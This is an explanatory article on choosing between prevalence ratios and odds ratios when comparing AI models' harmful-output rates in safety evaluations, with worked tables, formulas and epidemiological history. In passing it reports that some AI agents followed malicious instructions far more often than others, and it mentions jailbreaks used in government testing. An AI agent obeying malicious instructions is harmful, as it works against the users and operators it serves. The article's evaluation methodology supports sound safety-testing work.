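# Prevalence ratios and odds ratios for comparing harmful-output rates between AI models

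## What a binary safety evaluation measures and how two models can be compared

In a binary safety evaluation, a language model answers a fixed set of prompts and a judge labels each response harmful or not harmful. The share of responses labeled harmful is the model's harmful-output rate. Developers, academic groups and government testers use these rates to work out which of two models is safer, and by how much.

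Two models' rates of harmful responses are often compared using either a prevalence ratio or an odds ratio. The prevalence ratio is one model's rate divided by the other's. The odds ratio is one model's odds of a harmful response divided by the other's, where the odds are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of responses that are not harmful. Both measures come from epidemiology, where researchers use them to compare how common a disease is in two groups. The two ratios differ unless the models have the same rate, sometimes by a lot.

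Published comparisons do not always give a prevalence ratio or an odds ratio. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to harmful requests made in a single message "somewhat more often" than its predecessors. To replace that phrase with a number, someone has to choose which measure to use.

### From prompts to a rate

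A binary safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts. Many sets consist of requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and the harmful-output rate on such prompts is called the attack success rate. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses a milder mix of 600 prompts: all 450 from XSTest, a benchmark for models that refuse too much, and 150 from Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of safeguards.

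Each model then answers the prompts, ideally under the same settings. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on every prompt with the same standing instructions, the same length limit and a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. With so little randomness, one response per prompt is a natural choice. At higher temperatures, a tester may collect several responses per prompt, and the denominator of the harmful-output rate is then the number of responses rather than the number of prompts.

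When every model answers the same prompts, the evaluation has a paired design. Hu and colleagues ran six models on their 600 prompts, which gave them 3,600 responses to label. CAISI departs from strict pairing only when it adds jailbreaks (wordings meant to defeat a model's safeguards). It picks the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, so two models may face different text.

A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels each output. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge is a language model that returns a single word, SAFE or HARMFUL. A program converts SAFE to 0 and HARMFUL to 1. The attack success rate, like any harmful-output rate, is the mean of these values.

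Evaluators choose which responses to score as 1, though. *When Do Model Internals Help?* labels a response HARMFUL only if it gives concrete, usable information that materially assists a harmful request. Hu and colleagues grade severity from 0 to 3 in four categories (sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm) and count anything above 0 as harmful. In their separate human-labeled set, one prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an instrument of torture. The model explained how the device worked, and the response got a medium grade for violence. It would very likely not have counted as HARMFUL under the first rubric, because nobody had asked for help in hurting anyone.

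The rate also depends on the cut-off. In that human-labelled set, 141 of 1,250 responses (11.3%) scored above 0, with 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. Recalculating with the cut-off at medium gives (39 + 7)/1,250 = 3.7%, and at high, 7/1,250 = 0.6%.

Rewording the judge's instructions can change the measured harmful-output rate, even when the substance of the rubric stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found harmful rates between 13.3% and 37.5% for one model, DeepSeek V3, across twelve wordings of the judge's prompt. A harmful-output rate therefore depends on the prompt set and the judge as well as the model, so dividing one model's rate by another's makes sense only when both models were evaluated with the same prompt set and judge.

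The rate also depends on which responses are included in the denominator. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, has a third label for disputed cases. Its refusal rate uses all responses as the denominator, while its unsafe rate excludes the disputed ones. A reader needs to know which denominator was used to convert a published percentage back into counts.

### The two-by-two table

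Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, once each. The judge labels 200 of model A's responses harmful and 100 of model B's. Epidemiologists would put these counts in a two-by-two table, which has a row for each model and a column for each outcome and contains all the information needed for a simple comparison.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 300 | 500 |
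| Model B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Model B is the reference, so its rate or odds go in the denominator. Model A's harmful-output rate is p1, and model B's is p0.

| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, model A | p1 | 200/500 | 40% |
| Rate, model B | p0 | 100/500 | 20% |
| Odds, model A | p1/(1−p1) | 0.40/0.60 | 0.67 |
| Odds, model B | p0/(1−p0) | 0.20/0.80 | 0.25 |
| Prevalence ratio (PR) | p1/p0 | 0.40/0.20 | 2.0 |
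| Odds ratio (OR) | odds of A / odds of B | 0.667/0.25 | 2.67 |
| Risk difference | p1−p0 | 40% − 20% | 20 percentage points |

The prevalence ratio of 2.0 means that A's responses to these prompts were harmful twice as often as B's.

The odds ratio of 2.67 is harder to picture. A gave two harmful responses for every three harmless ones, and B gave one for every four, so A's odds of 2/3 are 2.67 times B's odds of 1/4. This does not mean that A is 2.67 times as likely to give a harmful response. Martinez, Leotti and colleagues (2017) point out in *Odds Ratio or Prevalence Ratio?*, their review of veterinary studies, that "X times as likely" compares probabilities, not odds. If A were 2.67 times as likely as B to give a harmful response, its rate would be 2.67 × 20% = 53%, or about 267 harmful responses instead of the 200 the judge found.

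The Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for reviews of medical trials, has a section on this confusion in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) write there that both ratios are valid, but that misreading one as the other is quite common in published work. Reading an odds ratio as a prevalence ratio exaggerates decreases as well as increases. If A is the reference model instead, the prevalence ratio for B is 0.5 and the odds ratio is 0.375. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the prevalence ratio will believe that B's rate of harmful responses is 62.5% lower than A's, when it is 50% lower.

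They advise converting an odds ratio into a ratio of rates before interpreting it. Here, multiplying B's odds by the odds ratio gives the other model's odds, 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.667, which correspond to a rate of 0.667/1.667 = 40%. The conversion requires B's rate, so a reader who has only the odds ratio cannot do it.

The risk difference of 20 percentage points means 20 extra harmful responses per 100 prompts. Neither ratio shows this, since a prevalence ratio of 2.0 would also result from rates of 2% and 1%, a difference of one point. The same difference can also correspond to different ratios. A two-point difference could be an increase from 58% to 60% or a tripling from 1% to 3% (an example from Higgins and colleagues). Either ratio is therefore a poor summary of two models on its own and should be reported with both rates.

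Of the six models that Hu and colleagues tested, grok-4 had the highest harmful-output rate (20.2%) and gpt-oss-120b the lowest (8.0%). Calculated from these rates, the prevalence ratio is 20.2/8.0 = 2.5, the odds ratio is (0.202/0.798)/(0.080/0.920) = 2.9, and the difference is 12.2 percentage points.

A ratio of 2.0 means "twice as likely" or "100% more likely". Strictly speaking, "two times more likely" means a ratio of 3.0, because "more" refers to the increase above 1. An Oregon State textbook chapter, *Introduction to 2 x 2 Tables, Epidemiologic Study Design, and Measures*, warns about this and recommends "times as high". Few writers follow this rule. For example, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average "12 times more likely" than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Most readers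 will take that as twelve times as likely. Both readings compare probabilities, so only a ratio of rates can support the claim.

### Why "prevalence"

In epidemiology, prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Incidence counts new cases over a period among people who did not have the condition at the start. Prevalence studies are cross-sectional, and the Oregon State chapter compares them to a snapshot.

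A safety evaluation is a snapshot, because the tester runs a fixed version of a model on a fixed prompt set and looks at the responses once. The tester also knows every denominator, since 500 prompts went in and 500 labels came out. This avoids a problem with case-control studies in medicine, where the investigators decide how many sick and how many healthy people to recruit. The share of sick people in the sample then reflects that decision, not how common the disease is in the population, so a ratio of such shares would be worthless.

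The term "prevalence ratio" does not fit perfectly, because a tester decides which model gets which prompt, which resembles an experiment more than a survey. A paired design is close to a crossover trial, in which every participant receives every treatment. In a trial, the same quantity is called the risk ratio, or relative risk, and is calculated the same way. Martinez and colleagues describe the prevalence ratio as mathematically identical to the relative risk, although they would keep the first term for cross-sectional studies. Higgins and colleagues treat "risk ratio" and "relative risk" as interchangeable. For models A and B, the prevalence ratio, risk ratio and relative risk are all p1/p0 = 2.0.

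The words "rate" and "prevalence" can both mislead here. Higgins and colleagues try to reserve "rate" for events per unit of time, whereas an attack success rate is a proportion that doesn't involve time. "Prevalence" may suggest how often a model misbehaves in daily use, which this kind of evaluation does not measure. Hu and colleagues note that annotators wrote their 1,250 human-labelled prompts to cover categories and severity levels, so the results do not estimate the prevalence of harm in natural traffic. Similarly, model A's 40% describes its results on 500 prompts and does not mean that four in ten conversations with A go wrong.

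Some epidemiologists would not use the prevalence ratio here. The Oregon State chapter reserves the risk ratio for incidence and teaches the odds ratio for cross-sectional data. In its worked example, three of four smokers and two of six non-smokers have high blood pressure. The chapter reports a risk ratio of 2.27 (2.25 without rounding) when it treats these ten people as a cohort followed over time, and an odds ratio of 6.0 when it treats the same data as cross-sectional. A reader can also calculate the prevalence ratio from the cross-sectional data by dividing 3/4 by 2/6, which gives 2.25.

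### Where odds ratios come from

Although the prevalence ratio is easy to calculate, analysts often report odds ratios instead, mostly because of the software they use. Martinez and colleagues and *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* both trace the popularity of the odds ratio to logistic regression, a widely used statistical model for yes/no outcomes. Logistic regression describes the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms, such as one for the AI model and one for the prompt category, and undoing the logarithm turns each term into an odds ratio. A plain table of four counts doesn't require regression, but an analyst who uses logistic regression to adjust for prompt category will get an odds ratio by default.

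Odds are useful for comparing models whose success rates range from near 0% to near 100%, because a scale based on odds can keep rising without implying a rate above 100%. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses both rates and odds. For safeguards, it gives the share of responses that its graders scored as fully compliant with a harmful request. For capabilities, it uses a point scale on which a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. That gain raises a 50% success rate (odds of 1) to about 91% (odds of 10), and a 1% success rate to about 9%. The same tenfold increase in odds therefore multiplies the lower success rate by about nine but does not even double the higher one.

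The 500-prompt results thus give a prevalence ratio of 2.0, an odds ratio of 2.67 and a difference of 20 percentage points, all of them correct. Readers will want one sentence saying how many times as likely model A is as model B to give a harmful response. Which ratio belongs in that sentence, and how far off would the sentence be if it used the other one?

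## Why epidemiologists came to prefer prevalence ratios, and which reasons carry over

The sentence needs the prevalence ratio, because "how many times as likely" means a ratio of rates. Epidemiologists have argued over the two measures since the early 1990s, and many now prefer the prevalence ratio when an outcome is common. Some of their reasons concern the people who read statistics, so they apply to any subject. Others depend on how diseases begin and end, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model's responses.

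### How the odds ratio spread from case-control studies to surveys

The odds ratio became a standard measure because researchers have few alternatives in case-control studies. They choose how many sick people to recruit, so they cannot calculate disease rates, but the odds ratio does not depend on the number recruited.

In 1951 the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that for a rare disease, this odds ratio also comes close to the ratio of rates the investigators would have liked to calculate. When nearly everyone is healthy, dividing the number of sick people by the number of healthy people gives almost the same result as dividing it by the total number of people. Epidemiologists call this the rare-disease assumption and often take "rare" to mean below 10%. Martinez and colleagues note in their veterinary review that the disease has to be rare in both groups.

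A cross-sectional survey selects people without regard to whether they are ill, so it gives the rates directly, without the assumption. Researchers still used odds ratios for surveys because they analyzed the data with logistic regression. Barros and Hirakata (2003), in *Alternatives for logistic regression in cross-sectional studies*, found that 37 of the 110 cross-sectional studies in the 1998 issues of two epidemiology and public health journals used logistic regression.

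The dispute began when Lee and Chia proposed the prevalence ratio for such data in 1993. Strömberg defended the odds ratio the following year, and several others then sided with Lee and Chia. In *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies*, Reichenheim and Coutinho (2010) summarize the objections that the odds ratio was hard to interpret and communicate, that it was far from the prevalence ratio when outcomes were common, and that people mistook it for a ratio of risks. *Some recent developments in occupational epidemiology* (1994) called the odds ratio from logistic regression "currently popular but unintelligible".

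Zocchetti and colleagues (1997) derived the algebra relating the two ratios in *Relationship Between Prevalence Rate Ratios and Odds Ratios in Cross-Sectional Studies*. Unless both ratios equal 1, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the prevalence ratio, and the gap depends much more on how common the disease is than on what share of people were exposed. (In a safety evaluation with equal numbers of responses from two models, the "exposed" share is always half.) They concluded that researchers should choose between the ratios on epidemiological grounds, not by what their software offers.

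The regression methods that estimate prevalence ratios did become more common. Reichenheim and Coutinho's Medline search found 20 papers using them from 1990–1994 and 262 from 2005–2009. According to Martinez and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Journal of Epidemiology* have officially discouraged odds ratios wherever a study allows another measure. But odds ratios are still used. In *Reporting of structural population assumptions in prevalence-based studies of animal feeding operations*, Martinez, Sargeant and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies of people living near large livestock farms, and 11 used logistic regression and reported odds ratios.

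### What happened when readers took an odds ratio for a ratio of rates

The best-known misreading concerns an experiment that resembles a safety evaluation, with physicians in place of the model. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, showed each of 720 physicians one recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Every actor used the same scripts, and the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of 144 versions of the case, which differed in the patient's race, sex, age and clinical details. Each physician then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, a procedure for examining the heart.

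Physicians referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of Black patients. The percentages for men and women happened to be the same, 90.6% and 84.7%. For both comparisons the paper reported an odds ratio of 0.6, and its abstract gave the odds ratios without the referral rates. Recalculating from the rates gives:

- Prevalence ratio: 0.847/0.906 = 0.93
- Odds ratio: (0.847/0.153)/(0.906/0.094) = 0.57, which rounds to the published 0.6

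So physicians were about 6.5% less likely to refer Black patients than white patients, but the news coverage reported a much larger difference. In February 1999, California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* column repeated a newspaper report that Black people and women were "40% less likely" to get a referral. The trade article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) went further, reporting that Black women received just 40% of the referrals that white men did.

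That last figure came from a second analysis, in which Schulman and colleagues split the patients into four groups. Black men and white women had the same odds of referral as white men (odds ratios of 1.0), while Black women had an odds ratio of 0.4. Schulman and colleagues did not report the four referral rates, but we can approximate them. If the other three groups each had a referral rate of 90.6%, the rate for Black women must have been 2 × 84.7 − 90.6 = 78.8% for all women to average 84.7%. These rates give an odds ratio of (0.788/0.212)/(0.906/0.094) = 0.39, close to the published value, and a prevalence ratio of 0.788/0.906 = 0.87, which means Black women were referred about 87% as often as white men.

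By the time the journal printed a correction of sorts in July, the White House had held meetings about the study and there was talk of congressional hearings. California Healthline reported that the authors conceded odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and the journal's editors took responsibility for the media's overinterpretation. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that the difference in treatment mattered however anyone reported it. He had a point, since the misreading changed the size of the difference and not its direction, but people also use the size to decide how urgent a problem is.

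One famous case does not show how common the mistake is. Martinez and colleagues offer a count, from 56 cross-sectional studies that ten veterinary journals published between 2013 and 2016. In 47 of them the outcome had a prevalence above 10%, and 46 of those 47 reported odds ratios. The reviewers judged that 31 of the 46 described the odds ratio in the wrong terms:

| Wording used for the odds ratio | Articles |
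|---|---|
| "Risk" | 20 |
| "Likelihood" | 2 |
| "Probability" | 1 |
| "Odds" together with "more likely" or "less likely" | 8 |
| Correct wording, or no direct interpretation | 15 |

These are counts of wording, and the reviewers were strict. "More likely" is true of any odds ratio above 1 if no number is attached, and most of the disagreements between the two reviewers were about such phrases. Their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.6). Excluding the last eight articles still leaves 23 of 46, or half.

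This reason for preferring the prevalence ratio carries over fully to AI models, because it concerns how readers interpret the ratio. The readers of a safety evaluation include journalists and officials, and there is no reason to expect them to interpret odds more accurately than veterinary researchers do in peer-reviewed papers.

### Common outcomes and known denominators

Misreading an odds ratio as a prevalence ratio does little harm if the two are close. Barros and Hirakata measured the gap in a survey of about 1,200 children in Pelotas, Brazil, using three outcomes of different prevalence. Each comparison adjusted for one other factor, such as social class.

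| Outcome | Prevalence | Prevalence ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child underweight | 4% | 2.48 | 2.64 |
| Child has asthma | 31% | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| Mother in a paid job | 51% | 1.69 | 3.75 |

For underweight children, a reader who confuses the two ratios is off by 6%. For mothers' employment, the odds ratio is more than twice the prevalence ratio. In a simpler example from Deddens and Petersen's *Approaches for estimating prevalence ratios*, 80 of 100 exposed people and 50 of 100 unexposed people have a disease, so the prevalence ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

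Whether this reason carries over depends on the models and the prompts. Hu and colleagues found harmful-output rates from 8.0% to 20.2%, which are high enough for the two ratios to differ visibly. On prompts that current models nearly always refuse, both models' rates may be well under 1%, and the two ratios are then nearly equal.

A safety evaluation shares the survey's other advantage of giving the rates directly, so a tester does not need Cornfield's approximation.

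Barros and Hirakata give another reason, based on confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome. Adjusting an odds ratio for a confounder is not equivalent to adjusting a prevalence ratio for it, so an adjusted odds ratio can mislead a reader who wants a prevalence ratio, and not only by being too large. This reason matters less for AI models, because in a paired design both models answer the same prompts and the mix of prompts cannot favor either one. It matters somewhat more when the models face different text, as in CAISI's tests with a separate jailbreak for each model.

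### The defense of the odds ratio from incidence and duration

Defenders of the odds ratio did not dispute that it is larger than the prevalence ratio. Pearce (2004), in *Effect measures in prevalence studies*, answered that a difference between two measures does not show which is more valid. Pearce argued that the prevalence odds ratio (the odds ratio from a survey) needs fewer assumptions to estimate the ratio of incidence rates, which is what epidemiologists usually care about.

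Reichenheim and Coutinho set out this argument in full. A survey counts the people who are ill at one moment. That number depends on how often people fall ill and also on how long they stay ill, while a researcher looking for causes mostly wants to know the first. In a stable population, as many people fall ill each year as recover or die. Suppose healthy people fall ill at a rate I per year and the illness lasts T years on average. The balance is then:

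healthy × I = ill / T, and therefore ill / healthy = I × T

The left side of the second equation is the odds of being ill. Dividing the odds in the exposed group by those in the unexposed group gives the ratio of the incidence rates multiplied by the ratio of the durations. If the illness lasts equally long in both groups, the durations cancel and the odds ratio equals the ratio of incidence rates, however common the illness is.

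In their example, 50% of exposed people and 25% of unexposed people are ill, so the prevalence ratio is 2.0 and the odds ratio is 3.0. If the illness lasts one year in both groups, the incidence rates are 1.0 and 0.333 per year, and exposed people fall ill at three times the rate of unexposed people, which matches the odds ratio. On this view, the prevalence ratio is misleading because it understates the difference in incidence, and the gap between the two ratios is a reason to prefer the odds ratio.

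The prevalence ratio also can't stand in for a ratio of risks over some period. With the same incidence rates, the ratio of the shares who fall ill is 2.0 after 1.45 years of follow-up but 1.2 after five years, because by then most people in both groups have been ill. Researchers can't tell from a survey which period its prevalence ratio would correspond to.

The argument has five conditions. The population must be stable, the illness must not remove people from one group faster than from the other, and its average duration must be the same in both. The exposure must also come before the illness, and the illness must not influence the exposure. The condition on duration is easy to break, and breaking it can reverse the comparison. If the illness lasts ten times as long in the exposed group, the same prevalences of 50% and 25% correspond to an incidence ratio of 3.0/10 = 0.3, so the exposed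 group falls ill less often.

Thompson and colleagues objected in 1998 that real surveys rarely meet such conditions. Reichenheim and Coutinho fairly reply that violations also distort the prevalence ratio. But researchers seldom check whether the conditions hold. Martinez, Sargeant and colleagues reviewed 15 livestock-farm studies and found that none discussed any of the conditions the reviewers looked for.

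Reichenheim and Coutinho respond to the complaint about misreading by arguing that we shouldn't blame a measure because people misunderstand it. That may be fair, but anyone deciding which number to publish still has to expect the misunderstanding.

The argument doesn't apply to an ordinary safety evaluation of a language model, because a response has no duration. The model produces it, the judge labels it once, and the next response starts afresh. Harmful responses don't accumulate and recover the way patients do, so there is no underlying ratio of incidence rates for the odds ratio to estimate. The tester wants to know the probability that a response is harmful.

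Reichenheim and Coutinho, who argue most fully for the odds ratio in surveys, make an exception that fits safety evaluations. When a survey can be used to reconstruct what happened to a fixed group of people between a known start and a known end, they recommend the ratio of risks and the regression methods that estimate it. Their example is a survey of one-year-olds whose mothers recall the children's birth weight and report whether they have reached a developmental milestone, such as sitting unaided. A fixed set of 500 prompts, each of which gets one response and one label, has the same structure, so their recommendation supports using the prevalence ratio for a safety evaluation.

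The exception holds only if people do not drop out for reasons connected with the outcome. In a safety evaluation, the dropouts correspond to responses that testers leave out of the denominator. If the judge marks borderline responses as disputed and the tester excludes them, as *Who Judges the Judges?* does for its unsafe rate, the excluded responses are probably not a random selection.

Duration would matter if a jailbreak could push a model into a harmful state lasting several turns of a long conversation, and a tester sampled turns at random. Suppose two models both enter this state at a rate of 2% per safe turn, but one stays in it for ten turns on average and the other for five. The odds that a sampled turn is harmful are 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 for the first model and 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 for the second, which correspond to 16.7% and 9.1% of turns. The odds ratio is 2.0 because the durations differ,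 even though both models enter the harmful state at the same rate. A tester with this kind of data would do better to measure how often each model enters the state and how long it stays there than to rely on either the prevalence ratio or the odds ratio.

### When harmful responses are in the sample because someone flagged them

The odds ratio's original advantage does carry over to one kind of AI data. A company may keep every response that a classifier or user flagged as harmful, but only a small share of the others, to save storage or reviewers' time. Like Cornfield's investigators, an analyst who receives these records can still estimate the odds ratio between two models without knowing what share of the unflagged responses was kept, provided it was the same for both models.

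Take the earlier counts for models A and B, and suppose they come from a company's logs instead of a test. The company keeps all the harmful responses and a random 10% of the rest. (The counts below are the expected ones, and a real random sample would vary a little.)

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, full log | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Model B, full log | 100 | 400 | 20% |
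| Model A, kept records | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| Model B, kept records | 100 | 40 | 71% |

In the kept records, the ratio of the harmful shares is 0.870/0.714 = 1.2, far from the true prevalence ratio of 2.0. The odds ratio is (200/30)/(100/40) = 2.67, the same as in the full log. Keeping a tenth of the harmless responses makes both models' odds ten times as large, and the factor of ten cancels in the odds ratio.

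An analyst who knows the sampling fractions can also recover the rates. Each harmless record stands for 1/0.10 = 10 responses, so model A had 30 × 10 = 300 harmless responses and model B had 40 × 10 = 400. The rates are 200/500 = 40% and 100/500 = 20%, and the prevalence ratio is 2.0. A company that discards logs should therefore write down what share it kept.

Without the fractions, the analyst can estimate only the odds ratio. If harmful responses are rare in the full log, as Cornfield assumed for disease, the odds ratio is close to the prevalence ratio. With true rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, for example, the prevalence ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.004. But the analyst cannot tell from the kept records whether harm is rare, and needs other evidence for that.

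A different way of sampling avoids the odds ratio. *Classification of study designs* (Pearce, 2012) distinguishes studies by whether the denominator is everyone at risk, which gives a risk ratio, or only those who stayed healthy, which gives an odds ratio. The same distinction applies to logs. If the company keeps all the harmful responses and, separately, a random 10% of *all* responses whatever their label, the second sample contains 50 responses from each model. Dividing each model's harmful count by 50 gives 200/50 = 4 and 100/50 = 2. The ratio of these is the prevalence ratio, 2.0, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing that the fraction was 10%.

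All of this holds only if the company uses the same sampling fractions for both models. Suppose the flagging system catches every harmful response from model A but only half of those from model B. The company then keeps 50 flagged responses from B and 45 of the 450 unflagged ones, and the odds ratio becomes (200/30)/(50/45) = 6.0, more than twice the true value of 2.67. This could easily happen if users report problems with a well-known model more often than with an obscure one.

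A reviewer can correct the rate by checking the unflagged records, which include some of the missed harmful responses. About 5 of model B's 45 unflagged records should turn out to be harmful. Because the company kept one unflagged response in ten, those 5 represent 50 harmful responses in the full log, which brings model B's rate back to (50 + 50)/500 = 20%.

Incident reports alone aren't enough to calculate either ratio, because they don't include harmless responses. For example, a public database might list 200 incidents for model A and 100 for model B. If A handled a million requests and B handled 250,000, B has the higher rate of reported incidents (0.04%, compared with 0.02% for A) despite having fewer reports.

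## How far the two ratios diverge as failure rates rise

A test that records every response, including harmless ones, provides enough data to calculate both ratios. The gap between them depends only on how often each model responds safely. It is too small to matter when both models rarely fail, but in one US government comparison from 2025, the odds ratio is about fifteen times the prevalence ratio.

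### The formula linking the two ratios

The odds ratio is p1/(1−p1) divided by p0/(1−p0). Regrouping the terms gives:

OR = (p1/p0) × (1−p0)/(1−p1) = PR × (1−p0)/(1−p1)

A model's safe rate, 1−p, is the share of its responses that the judge did not label harmful. The odds ratio is the prevalence ratio multiplied by the reference model's safe rate and divided by the compared model's safe rate. For models A and B from the 500-prompt example, that is 2.0 × 0.80/0.60 = 2.67. Gnardellis, Notara and colleagues (2022) give the same formula for medical studies in *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*.

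The multiplier (1−p0)/(1−p1) also determines which ratio is larger. If the compared model is more harmful, its safe rate is lower, so the multiplier is above 1 and the odds ratio is larger than the prevalence ratio. If it is less harmful, the multiplier is below 1 and the odds ratio is smaller. This proves Zocchetti and colleagues' finding that the odds ratio is further from 1 than the prevalence ratio unless the two rates are equal.

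*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (Gallis and Turner, 2019) describes a trial in which doctors prescribed antibiotics to 78% of patients in the control group and 64% of those who got a rapid test first. The formula also works here, where the ratio of the rates is below 1. That ratio is 0.82, the multiplier is 0.22/0.36 = 0.61, and the odds ratio is 0.82 × 0.61 = 0.50. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a ratio of rates would think the test had halved antibiotic use, when the actual reduction was 18%.

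A second form of the multiplier is often more convenient. Since 1−p0 equals (1−p1) + (p1−p0), dividing by 1−p1 gives:

(1−p0)/(1−p1) = 1 + (p1−p0)/(1−p1)

When the compared model is the more harmful one, the percentage by which the odds ratio exceeds the prevalence ratio is the risk difference divided by that model's safe rate. For A and B, this is 0.20/0.60, or 33%.

### The same prevalence ratio at higher and higher rates

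In each row below, the compared model gives harmful responses exactly twice as often as the reference model.

| Reference model | Compared model | PR | Multiplier | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.99/0.98 = 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2.0 | 0.60/0.20 = 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 45% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 | 11.0 |

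The odds ratio keeps growing beyond the last row. At 49% and 98% it is 51, and at 49.9% and 99.8% it is 501.

The same thing happens with any fixed prevalence ratio above 1. Call that ratio r, so that p1 = r × p0. The odds ratio then exceeds the prevalence ratio by this proportion:

(p1−p0)/(1−p1) = (r−1)p0/(1−r×p0)

As p0 rises, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the gap widens. Because p1 cannot exceed 100%, p0 cannot exceed 1/r. Cummings (2009), in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, gives the example of a reference rate of 50%, which rules out any ratio of rates above 2. As p0 approaches 1/r, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero while the top approaches (r−1)/r, which is more than zero, so the gap has no upper limit.

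Real data can fall near the bottom of the table. Gnardellis and colleagues reanalyzed a breast cancer study in which 26 of 34 patients with one type of tumor died within five years, compared with 38 of 98 patients with another type. The death rates were 76% and 39%, a ratio of 1.97. The odds ratio is 5.13, which is 1.97 multiplied by the ratio of the survival rates (0.612/0.235 = 2.60).

### The same difference at higher and higher rates

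Now suppose the difference stays at 10 percentage points while both rates rise.

| Reference model | Compared model | PR | Multiplier | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 3.00 | 1.12 | 3.35 |
| 25% | 35% | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| 45% | 55% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 65% | 75% | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| 85% | 95% | 1.12 | 3.00 | 3.35 |

The prevalence ratio falls steadily from 3.00 to 1.12, while the odds ratio falls and then rises back to its starting value. In the last row, the two models respond safely 15% and 5% of the time, the reverse of their harmful-output rates in the first row. The prevalence ratio and the multiplier therefore swap values, so their product, the odds ratio, is the same in both rows.

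An odds ratio of 3.35 could mean that harmful responses tripled from a low level, or that both models nearly always fail and the compared model gives a third as many safe responses as the reference model. A tester who cares about the few remaining safe responses may fairly object that a prevalence ratio of 1.12 makes the second case look minor. But readers can't distinguish the two cases from the odds ratio alone, whereas they can if both models' failure rates are published.

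### High rates alone do not separate the ratios

The prevalence ratio and the odds ratio move far apart only when at least one model's rate of harmful responses is high and the two models' rates differ substantially. If two models both give harmful responses 90% of the time, both ratios are 1. If the rates are 80% and 82%, the prevalence ratio is 1.025 and the odds ratio is 1.14, a gap of 11%. This is smaller than the 12.5% gap for rates of 10% and 20%, even though 80% and 82% are far higher rates.

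Small gaps between ratios can still mislead when a writer turns them into percentages. A prevalence ratio of 1.025 means "2.5% more likely", and someone who reads the odds ratio the same way gets "14% more likely". Subtracting 1 from each ratio explains why:

- PR − 1 = (p1−p0)/p0
- OR − 1 = (p1−p0)/[p0 × (1−p1)]

Reading the odds ratio as a percentage difference in failure rates overstates the true difference by a factor of 1/(1−p1), where p1 is the compared model's failure rate. If that model fails 82% of the time, the percentage from the odds ratio is 1/0.18 = 5.6 times the true one, however close the reference model's rate is. If it fails 2% of the time, the percentage is only 2% too large.

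The higher rate affects the multiplier more than the lower rate does. With rates of 10% and 50%, the multiplier is 0.90/0.50 = 1.80. Raising the higher rate by five points, to 55%, increases the multiplier to 2.00. Raising the lower rate by five points instead, to 15%, reduces the multiplier only to 1.70.

### The 10% rule works only if both rates are low

Versions of the rare-disease assumption differ on whose rate has to be below 10%. Gallis and Turner apply the limit to the reference group. *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (Tsubota and Beppu, 2025) gives rates of at most 10% in both groups as its example of a rare outcome. *What's the Relative Risk?* (Zhang and Yu, 1998), a much-cited article, can be read either way, because its text refers to the whole study population and its graph shows the incidence among unexposed people.

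Only the version that covers both groups is safe. Take the less harmful model as the reference. Its safe rate cannot be above 100%, so the multiplier cannot be above 1/(1−p1), where p1 is the higher of the two rates. This gives the largest possible gap for any higher rate, whatever the other model does:

| Higher of the two rates | Largest possible excess of OR over PR |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
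| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

If both models have failure rates below 10%, the odds ratio and the prevalence ratio differ by at most 11%, which is smaller than the sampling error in most tests.

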